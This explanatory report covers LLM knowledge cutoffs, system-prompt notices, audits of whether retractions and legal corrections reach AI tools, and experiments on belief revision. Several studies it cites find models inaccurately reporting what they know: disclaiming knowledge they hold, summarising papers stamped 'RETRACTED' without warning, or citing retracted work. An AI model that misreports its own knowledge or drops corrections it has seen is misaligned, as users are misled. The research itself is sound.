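A model that could reliably identify its own knowledge cutoff could use it to determine when to stop asserting claims. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and twelve monthly series such as inflation.

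The researchers asked about each fact in four prompts. The first offered several possible values. The second offered each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess. The third asked for a prediction, again with a choice between claiming and disclaiming knowledge. The fourth added an instruction to answer as if it were a specified earlier date. The researchers measured accuracy only on the 1,340 facts that remained after controls, to stop models from scoring well by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing gives about 27% accuracy on these facts.

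| Model | Correct answers | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 apparently has twice as much knowledge as it reports. In one case it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave the exact figure, 55.51, as a guess. The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the correct answers cover only the controlled ones. The answer options also raise the score. If a model either answers from knowledge or guesses at random, with a 27% chance of being right, 76% correct answers correspond to knowledge of about two-thirds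 of the values, since (0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.67.

Qian and colleagues studied whether researchers can test a model's forecasting on past events, where the main danger is knowledge the model has but doesn't claim. When a system asserts facts, false claims to knowledge matter more. GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know, which would just meet the 0.95 threshold used earlier, and it disclaimed knowledge of almost every fact from after its measured boundary. It claimed to know share prices only 5% of the time, although it was right 59% of the time, but that caution is appropriate for exact figures. Llama-3.3-70B was right about only 58% of the facts it claimed to know, so a system that relied on those claims would assert many falsehoods.

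Llama's claims of knowledge also extended past the end of its measured knowledge. The researchers took a model's knowledge to end when its accuracy fell below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. By that measure, Llama's knowledge ended in mid-2021, but its claims extended to early 2023, seven quarters later. For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. These dates depend somewhat on the definition, and a looser threshold widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six.

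Llama-3.3-70B has at least three cutoffs. Meta states December 2023, the news questions in *LLMLagBench* give September 2023 after an earlier drop in February, and the financial facts give mid-2021. The later dates may be right for widely reported news but far too late for monthly exchange rates, so a cutoff measured on one subject is weak evidence of the cutoff for another.

Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date cut the share of its predictions that included a claim of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. A model's answer that includes the phrase "as of December 2020" may therefore still draw on later information.

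The study covers one economy, one response per prompt and a fixed choice of claims, and the models it tested are older than today's leading ones. The problem persists in newer models. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### Correcting a released model by instruction

Retraining a model to correct one fact would be slow and expensive. Companies can instead add the fact to the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* publishes the core instructions for the company's website and apps, so outsiders can see some of these patches.

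The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current president, had defeated Kamala Harris and had taken office on 20 January 2025. The prompt for Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, omits this notice. The programmer Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that without the notice the older model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that his claim to have won in 2020 was false. He attributes the removal to the newer model's later knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

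This explanation is only partly satisfying, because Opus 4.6 already had a reliable cutoff of May 2025, four months after the inauguration. Either the model was unreliable about one of the most widely reported facts in the world, or Anthropic had kept a notice written for an older model. Paleka and colleagues provide some support for the second possibility, citing a report that the same sentence appeared in a prompt for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff. In either case, a user could not have determined from the published cutoff alone whether the model needed the notice.

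The notice also calls Trump "the current president" without saying when Anthropic wrote it. A later notice, written for Claude Opus 5 about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is better on this point. Anthropic released those two models on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so it could not have learned of these events in training and, without the notice, might have told users that they never happened.

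Willison (2026) reproduced the notice on 9 August. Besides the dates, it links to Anthropic's statement and says that the model knows of these events "only from this notice". It also warns that things may have changed since, and tells the model to search for newer information if it can and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website. Anthropic's published prompt has the same account of the events but also mentions Fable 5.2, so Anthropic has updated the prompt since August and kept the notice.

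The notice is in effect a small certificate that gives a source, dated facts and a way to find newer information. By contrast, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an English prompt on a German page, has no notice about the suspension. That model's reliable cutoff is the end of June 2026, one day before access returned, so the episode falls in the period its training data probably cover worst.

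Some patches stay in use through several cutoffs. The prompts for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 all direct users with eating disorders to one American helpline and include a note that another, run by the National Eating Disorders Association, has closed. Anthropic kept this instruction even though the cutoff moved forward by 13 months between the first and last of these prompts. Older pages recommending the closed line probably still outnumber those reporting its closure, and giving someone the wrong number could do serious harm.

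These patches reach only some users, because Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to products that other businesses build on its models through its API. Those businesses have to write their own prompts. According to Willison, in April 2026 Anthropic was the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat products, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI and Google may well use similar notices.

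### What an instruction to search adds

A notice covers only the facts someone at the company thought to include. For everything else, the published prompts give general rules. Fable 5.1 should answer as a well-informed person in June 2026 would if talking to someone from today. If asked who holds an office, it should give the latest name it has, say that this may be out of date, and point the user to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny later events that it cannot check. This rule resembles Jülich's "undetermined".

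Rules of this kind produce an honest answer with an old record date. A search can bring that date up to the present, and the system may then regain the right to assert something without qualification. A model told to search when it is unsure will not search if it is confident, as in the blood-lead case. An instruction to search before answering certain kinds of question works even then. Willison reports that Anthropic doesn't publish the part of its instructions that contains the web search guidelines, so it is difficult to check how far the company's own products follow such an instruction.

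Searching has its own weaknesses. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may fail to identify a question as time-sensitive, or may find incomplete results. Publication dates can also mislead, because websites often change a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Prize announced that October. A search may also return a retracted paper without the retraction notice. A system that has searched should therefore give the date of its search and the sources it found, as a living review does.

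### Claims that expire first

"This is the latest version", "the problem is still open" and "no evidence exists" all say that something has not happened yet. A single release, proof or study makes them false. If such events arrive at a steady average rate of λ per month, the chance that a claim which was true at the cutoff still holds t months later is

P(still true) = e^(−λt).

The Transparency Hub records new Claude models in seven of the first ten months of 2026. With λ at 0.7 per month, a statement about which Claude model is newest has about a 50% chance of still being true after one month and about a 1.5% chance after six. Opus 5's training data could not cover its own release, which came two months after its cutoff, so its prompt has to supply that information. Such patches also go out of date. The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September lists Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the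 most recent models, and by November all four had successors.

The past rate can be a poor guide for claims that a problem is "still open". Many mathematical problems had been open for decades until OpenAI's October release. A system that estimated λ from earlier decades would have judged that it could safely call each of them open for years to come.

"No evidence exists" has a further weakness, because it relies on the silence of the training data. Let c be the chance that the data would include a relevant study if one existed. If they contain none,

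odds that a study exists = earlier odds × (1 − c).

Suppose the odds that a study exists start out even. For a well-covered period, with c at 0.9, the model's failure to recall one lowers the odds to 1 to 10. For the last months before the cutoff, c may be only 0.2, and the odds fall only to 4 to 5. The model could then say that it knows of no study, but it would have no right to assert that none exists, even on the day its training data end.

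| Flat claim | What a model can assert without searching |
|---|---|
| "X is the latest version." | "X was the latest version I know of, as of spring 2026." |
| "The problem is still open." | "I know of no solution published before spring 2026." |
| "No evidence exists." | "I know of no such study, and my information on recent months is thin." |
| "The legal limit is 30." | "The limit was 30 in the United States under the rules in force in 2023." |

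The last row differs because legal limits change slowly. If regulators revise a limit every 20 years on average, it has a 97.5% chance of staying the same for six months. That is high enough for the system to answer a curious reader without searching. For an employer deciding whether a worker needs treatment, the stakes could raise the threshold to 99%, and the system should search first. Developers should therefore require a search when a claim goes out of date quickly or an error could do serious harm, whether or not the model expresses doubt.

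If the system cannot search, a cutoff date measured on the same kind of question is safer to give than the developer's cutoff, which for Llama-3.3-70B would overstate the model's knowledge of financial facts by two and a half years. If nobody has measured one, the system should give the reliable cutoff instead of the training-data cutoff and add that its knowledge of the months before that date may be incomplete.

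## Audits of whether corrections and retractions reach AI models

A later training cutoff or an instruction to search helps only if the correction is in the system's training data or the sources it can search. A retraction notice may be missing from both, the system may fail to look it up or recall it, or the system may have it in its input and leave it out of the answer. Each failure needs a different fix, but most audits record only whether the user saw a warning, not why it was missing.

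### Training data without the corrections

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked four public datasets against three kinds of official correction: European Union corrigenda, which state how a faulty passage in a law should read; errata published by the editors of internet standards; and journal retractions. A corrigendum leaves the original publication unchanged, so anyone who collects only the original gets the error without the correction.

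The gap was widest in EurlexResources, a collection of EU law for training legal models. Gracia took corrections to a single language version (French, Italian or English) and looked up each passage in the act concerned. The search could distinguish the faulty wording from the correct one in 2,082 cases, and the dataset had the faulty wording in 1,989 of them (95.5%). The high figure is unsurprising, because he found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents he checked for them.

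In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable category, and excluding it leaves only 20. For example, the French text of a 2002 directive gave one year as the minimum period for keeping certain records, and the corrigendum changed it to two. A model that answers "one year" is repeating an official document, and a user who checks the original text will find the same error.

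Copies of the errors were much rarer on the general web, although Gracia's counts are minimums. In the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a very large collection of web pages, he found 124 of 1,764 corrected errors in EU law (7.0%), which a further check reduced to about 116. In a sample of FineWeb, the English counterpart, he found 60 of 2,321 verified errors in internet standards, or only 2 under a stricter rule about dates.

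Gracia matched 38,422 retracted papers by title and year against peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, and found about 12,200 of them. Judging by a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction for 79% of those papers, so most of them would appear in a model's training data as ordinary research. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that carry out research, points out that a system cannot discount retracted evidence if its context doesn't include the retraction. But many of the retracted papers may still have sound results. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and fabricated or falsified data for 7%.

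Researchers also carry retracted findings into new papers. Gracia sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Other works had cited 212 of these, or 53%, a year or more after the retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 citations. Gracia tried to check how the citing authors used the retracted work, but publishers' websites blocked many of these checks. None of the 24 citations he could confirm mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results.

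### Choosing between two versions of a law

On 24 October 2026 Gracia put 59 questions about serious corrected errors to five models, without giving them any documents. The models were Mistral 7B, Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. In 57% of the 295 answers, the model gave neither the faulty version nor the corrected one, though only one answer said that the model didn't know. Of the 127 answers that committed to a version, 57 (45%) gave the faulty one, with an interval of 31% to 60% after allowing for several models answering the same question. The faulty share was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for the rest.

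One question concerned a regulation on plastics that touch food. The original text makes a certain test optional, and the corrected text makes it mandatory. All five models answered that it was optional, an error that matters for safety.

A rate of 45% is close to chance. The next day, Gracia showed the same models each pair of passages side by side, in both orders, and asked which passage applied.

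| What the models saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages and the name of the act | 53.4% |
| The passages, the act, and a date and label for each version | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When the passages were labelled, these models chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time, while Mistral 7B did so only 65% of the time. But the labelled task is easy. The prompt explains that one passage comes from a corrigendum and the label identifies which, so someone who knew what a corrigendum was could answer without reading either passage. The result is still encouraging for systems that retrieve documents, because it shows that a larger model can use a correction label in its input. Whether labels in the training data would help as much is unknown.

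Gracia also looked for a direct link between faulty training data and faulty answers, and didn't find one. He used 1,602 pairs of passages to compare a legal model, trained on a collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model it was built on. He had predicted that the legal model would prefer the faulty wording at least 5 percentage points more often. The legal model preferred it in 53.0% of pairs and the general model did in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The chat models' errors may therefore come from other copies of the texts or from guesswork. The test also had no comparison questions about passages that nobody had corrected, so part of the 45% may just reflect how hard obscure legal details are.

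The study has other weaknesses, most of which Gracia reports himself. He registered each step in advance, but six of his control checks failed. In one, the search behind the 95.5% figure classified only 24 of 30 test cases correctly. He changed the rule after seeing this, and the new rule classified all 30 cases in a fresh sample correctly. A check on the matching of retracted papers also failed, so he measured its accuracy on 150 new cases and adjusted the count. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading, classifying and judging. A lawyer was supposed to review how serious the errors were, but ChatGPT and Gemini did so instead. The only human reviewer was a law student who checked the published examples and a few answers. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, a company that develops the measuring tool he used and knowledge software for businesses, so he has a commercial interest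 in showing that corrections go missing. The dataset counts are simple enough to remain credible despite most of these problems, but the ratings of seriousness and the judgments of model answers need a human check.

### What models recall about famous retractions

Notices missing from a few datasets may still reach a model through news reports, blogs and Wikipedia. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) chose 217 retracted or otherwise problematic papers that had attracted exceptional attention online, to give a model the best chance of having learned about the problems. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times per paper to rate the research on a British scale from one star to four.

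None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem, and 73% of the papers averaged three stars ("internationally excellent") or more. Only eight papers had drawn their first serious criticism after the model's cutoff, so timing doesn't explain these results. Some of the high ratings may have been fair, however, because journals had replaced 26 of the papers with corrected versions and another 11 had drawn only unofficial criticism.

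The researchers never asked whether a paper had been retracted "because that's not what a user would do", as Thelwall says in Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. That makes the test realistic, but the results can't distinguish a model that has no information about a retraction from one that has it but leaves it out. For two further papers, the team accidentally submitted the retraction notice in place of the abstract. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, which is slight evidence that the model gives lower scores when the notice is in its input.

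In a second test, the team took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. About two-thirds of the answers were that the claim was true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1.1% were that it was false. A "yes" could be correct where other studies support the claim, but at least one endorsed claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a single forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. The model's answers on public health were more cautious, and consistently cast doubt on COVID-19 claims about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination.

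Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, then tested this question directly on three models that run offline and cannot search: GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. All had stated or suspected cutoffs in mid-2024. The test covered 161 of the famous papers, all retracted before October 2023. GPT OSS missed 82% of the retractions, Gemma 84% and DeepSeek 88%. For GPT OSS, the time between the retractions and the cutoff may be shorter than the mid-2024 date suggests, because Pęzik and colleagues measured a sharp drop in its knowledge of news at September 2023.

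The models had some information about retractions, since all three correctly identified the same 14 papers, while independent guesses at their individual rates would have agreed on fewer than one. "No" answers often came with the explanation that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction. Thelwall infers that the models had scanned the text instead of using information from their training. That information may be in the weights but poorly connected to the paper's title, though an offline test cannot distinguish this from the information being absent.

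False claims of retraction were rare. When Thelwall ran the same test on 34,070 papers from eight journals, it produced 28 from titles and abstracts and 55 from full texts, although nearly half of the full-text attempts gave no usable answer. Some of the false claims included an invented retraction notice with a journal, a volume number and a finding of plagiarism.

The likelihood ratios used earlier for studies show what such answers are worth. From titles and abstracts, the three models together answered "retracted" for 15.1% of retracted papers and 0.057% of sound ones:

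- "Retracted" multiplies the odds by 0.151 / 0.00057, or about 260.
- "Not retracted" multiplies them by 0.849 / 0.999, or about 0.85.

If one paper in 500 has been retracted, a paper that a model labels "retracted" has only about a one in three chance of actually being retracted. The answer "not retracted" barely lowers the chance, from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 590. The calculation is rough, because the retracted papers were famous and the sound ones were not. The models would probably do worse on obscure retractions.

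### Chatbots that check a reference list

In April 2025, Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 publications and asked which ones to drop. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 50 were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the anaesthetist behind the starch trials. Another 50 were papers of his that journals had not retracted, and the other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

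On average the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The difference suggests that some chatbots were judging by the author's reputation. Reputation is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't justify asserting that a journal has retracted a particular paper. Some of the flagged Boldt papers may no longer count as false alarms, since journals have retracted more of his work in 2026.

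When the team repeated the exercise with seven of the chatbots in July, some answers were now hedges such as "worth double-checking". Metze calls this useless in practice, but a hedge does at least send the reader to the publisher's page, and a system that hasn't checked a paper isn't justified in giving a firmer verdict.

Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* reports that Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist in Berlin, objects to blaming the models, because people also struggle to discover retractions when journals and universities are reluctant to mark them. Her objection applies more to models without search than to tools with access to scholarly databases. OpenAlex flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's citation sample, so a product that looked up each paper in OpenAlex would have missed about 1% of them.

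### Warnings lost on the way to the answer

A system can also find a retracted paper and present it without a warning. For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 93 retracted papers on stem cells between December 2024 and February 2025. They rewrote each paper's conclusion as a question of the form "Which study concludes that…?" and asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3. They counted separately how often the systems used a retracted paper and how often they mentioned its retraction.

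Of its 93 answers, ChatGPT based 74 on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47, depending on the count. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper but invented a reference in 82 of its answers, so counting retracted citations alone would have ranked it first. Because the questions asked for exactly those studies, the fault was leaving out the retraction, which happened in more than a third of the cases where ChatGPT used such a paper and more than half of Grok's. The answers don't show whether the retraction notices had reached the models.

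Tay, an academic librarian, came closer to isolating the cause in hands-on tests in June 2025, described in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Tay compared a widely discussed retraction with a quiet one that had received a single news post. Ai2 Scholar QA, a research tool, warned about the famous paper but not the quiet one, perhaps because it relied on critical remarks in later papers. Undermind, another research tool, warned only about the quiet paper. Its record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, and its record for the famous one didn't. The research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web, caught both retractions.

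In other cases the retraction status was plainly available. Scite, a citation database, marked the famous paper as retracted in its search results, yet its AI assistant summarised the paper without saying so. Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" in bold across the page, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised it with no warning. Google's NotebookLM also tended to ignore the stamp unless the user asked about a retraction, so at least some of these tools could read the word and still left it out. Tay's test shows that each failure occurs, but it covered only two papers, too few to give a good estimate of how often.

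### How strict scoring affects the results

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues ran a larger comparison of nine free tools between June and September 2025, reported in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026). They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five that journals had retracted shortly before 23 May 2025. For each paper, they asked each tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. They counted a tool as fully handling a paper only if it got all five right.

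| Tool and version | Papers handled fully (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity, July 2025 | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace 1.5.1 | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS, July 2025 | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus, July 2025 | 0 | 6 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may rely on fixed databases that are not regularly synchronised with retraction records. MIT Technology Review had similar results in June 2025, when it asked research tools about 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Elicit referred to 5 of them, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 Scholar QA to 17, according to the report as excerpted by beSpacific.

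The scoring makes the tools look worse in the first column than they may seem in daily use. If a tool got each question right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right for only about a third of the papers. Answers that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. That is fair for a systematic review but severe for a casual reader, who has still been warned. The second column is more lenient, because a tool that never found the paper got credit for leaving it out.

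Fifteen papers are also too few to rank the tools precisely. The 95% interval for ChatGPT 5's success rate runs from about 30% to 75%, and the interval for a tool with no successes runs from 0 to about 20%. The gap between the best chatbot and the research tools is therefore probably real for papers like these, but the order of the chatbots could easily be due to chance. The answers also varied between attempts. Consensus's rating changed on a quarter of the repeated questions, and ChatGPT 4's changed on fewer than 3%.

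### Models of late 2026

Except for Gracia's tests, which used no search, all these audits cover models that developers have since replaced or that run offline. No systematic audit of late 2026's leading models with web search seems to have appeared by early December. Tay's results with web research modes suggest that such models would do better than the 2024 and 2025 figures, at least when they search.

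AI models still sometimes miss corrections and retractions. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 15 October 2026) describes asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT named a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and omitted that the journal had retracted it in 2017. Asked about a protein that regulates the immune response, it recommended as the "one authoritative citation" a 2015 paper retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. These two examples can't establish a rate, because people who investigate research misconduct chose them and didn't name the model version. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in August that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about them. Before publication, there may have been no correction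 for a search to find, but there was one afterwards.

To find out why a current system fails, an auditor would need its search logs as well as its answers. The logs would show whether the system searched for the paper and whether any page it opened carried the correction or retraction notice. The auditor could then tell whether the search missed the notice or the answer left it out. The sample should include quiet retractions, which users are least likely to catch, and sound papers on the same topics, so that a tool cannot score well by avoiding citations or calling every paper suspect.

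## Controlled experiments on models whose evidence changes

An audit can show that a chatbot left out a retraction, but it can seldom show why. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give a model some evidence, ask a question, remove or replace one piece of the evidence, and ask again. Because they chose the evidence, they know what was in the model's input and what the right answer was each time.

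### When a conclusion loses one of its supports

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models keep a conclusion when one reason for it is withdrawn but another remains. In their simplest task, a model has to pick whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. They then withdraw the statement "B has priority" and repeat the question, with the rest of the conversation still in view. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the matching case, A has priority and B has the highest score, so the answer should change from A to B once A's priority is withdrawn.

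When part of the evidence is withdrawn, the right answer is whatever follows from the evidence that remains. Nobody has asserted the opposite of the withdrawn part, and the right answer doesn't depend on what the model answered before.

The test covered ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every model answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, the models averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

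Park and colleagues also adapted three existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements, and in FOLIO it judges whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. ProofWriter most resembles the earlier example of two trials that support one conclusion about a drug. For example, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the researchers withdraw "Anne is blue", it still follows that she is quiet, because she is kind.

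The table gives average accuracy, with the figure in brackets for answers in which the model first wrote a brief reason.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Afterwards, if the answer should stay | Afterwards, if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
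| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

This is over-withdrawal, because the models give up a conclusion when they give up one of its supports. Doyle's truth maintenance program avoids this by looking for other support before it withdraws a conclusion. In the candidate task, the mistake is worse than a withdrawal because the model has to name somebody, so it asserts a false answer in place of a true one.

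The 93.1% is also less impressive than it looks, because some models that wrote out their reasons treated the withdrawal as if it disqualified the candidate and compared only the other two. This rule gives the right answer whenever the answer should change and the wrong one whenever it should stay the same. A model that followed it slightly more than half the time, and otherwise reasoned correctly, would score about 100% when the answer should change and 47% when it should stay the same, close to the observed averages. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the answer should change, the new answer is always "unknown", so a model could get the same uneven scores by answering "unknown" after every withdrawal. Some of the scores on those two tasks are low because the models had already got many of the questions wrong before the withdrawal.

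Withdrawing conclusions too readily would cause many errors with real retractions, because most conclusions survive them. About 79% did in the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues rechecked. The models chose the right candidate 46.7% of the time when the original conclusion still held and 93.1% of the time when it had changed. A system that updated the meta-analyses with the same accuracy would be right about 56% of the time (0.79 × 46.7% + 0.21 × 93.1%). A system that ignored every retraction would be right 79% of the time, although it would get every changed conclusion wrong.

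Older benchmarks could easily miss this problem. Belief-R (Bryan Wilie and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models keep or revise a conclusion when they receive a new premise, but it never removes one. According to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA (2025) removes premises only where the answer should change, and DeltaLogic (2026) counts "unknown" as correct whenever it removes support. A model that dropped its answer after every removal would do well on those parts of both benchmarks.

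### What reduces over-withdrawal

Asking the models for a brief written reason raised their accuracy on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5% in cases where the answer should stay the same. They still got about one in four of these cases wrong, although the task only requires comparing three numbers.

Instructions had a much smaller effect. One prompt contained the right rule, which was to decide from the remaining evidence and "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." Across five models and four tasks, prompts of this kind raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should stay the same, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. On FOLIO, these prompts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

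Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, worked far better. Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, kept the right candidate in 17.1% of cases before training and 99.8% afterwards. When the answer should stay the same, training on a task raised accuracy on that task by an average of 31 to 53 points. But models trained only on choosing candidates improved by just 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got almost 11 points worse on FOLIO. The models may have learned patterns specific to each task rather than a general way to check what evidence remains. A developer who trains a system on retracted drug trials should therefore test it separately on amended laws, for example.

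### Mistakes that models do not take back

Although models readily give up sound conclusions, Yang and Jia (2025) found in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* that they seldom give up their own mistakes. The researchers asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", took a wrong answer the model had produced, such as Hillary Clinton, and let the model continue writing from there. They used only mistakes that the model could recognise. For example, when asked separately where Clinton was born, the model named a different place.

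| Model | Mistakes taken back, birthplace and profession questions | Mistakes taken back, questions about celebrities' children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 1.5% |

Yang and Jia tested whether the models represented their wrong answers as correct while writing them, or represented them as wrong without indicating this in their output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 2,400 true and false answers to other questions, and called its output the model's "internal belief". The probe's output only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct, but it was much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer. The models therefore mostly represented their mistakes as correct when they wrote them, although they could supply the contrary fact when asked for it directly.

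The researchers then showed that this internal state affects what a model does. They computed the average activations after correct answers and after incorrect ones, took the difference v between the two averages, and changed the activations h at the end of a new answer:

h′ = h ± αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting v, which moves the activations towards "incorrect", made the models take back more than 70% of all their answers, while adding v made them take back almost none. But subtracting v did not make the models better at choosing which answers to take back. In one test with Llama, only about half of the answers it took back were wrong, the same as if it had chosen them at random.

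Part of the effect arose because Llama often ended its reply immediately after the name, before writing anything that might have exposed the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the name to make it continue raised the share of mistakes it took back from 26% to 57% on the birthplace and profession questions, but didn't raise the share on the questions about celebrities' children. Fine-tuning raised the shares to 85% and 90% and brought the internal reading closer to the truth.

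### Stubborn and easily swayed

The two findings are compatible because the models received different inputs. In Yang and Jia's experiment, the model received nothing new after answering, so nothing prompted it to reassess its answer. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the model received a notice that named the chosen candidate and took something away from them.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) produced both kinds of behaviour in a single experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model, whose advice and stated accuracy they controlled, and asked for a final answer. In some trials the prompt showed Gemma's original answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

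When Gemma's answer was visible to it and the advice was blank, it never changed that answer. Across all conditions, it changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those were visible.

Contrary advice had too much influence. Let p be the model's confidence in its answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, Bayes' rule changes the odds on the answer to

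[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) / a].

These odds are less than even only if p is less than a, so the model should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its earlier answer, it switched at confidence levels much higher than this threshold.

| Accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence at which it switched half the time |
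|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often deferred to an adviser who was right 50% of the time on questions with two options, which is no better than a coin flip. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. After contrary advice, the model switched answers in 85% of cases when it couldn't see its own answer, and still switched in 39% when it could.

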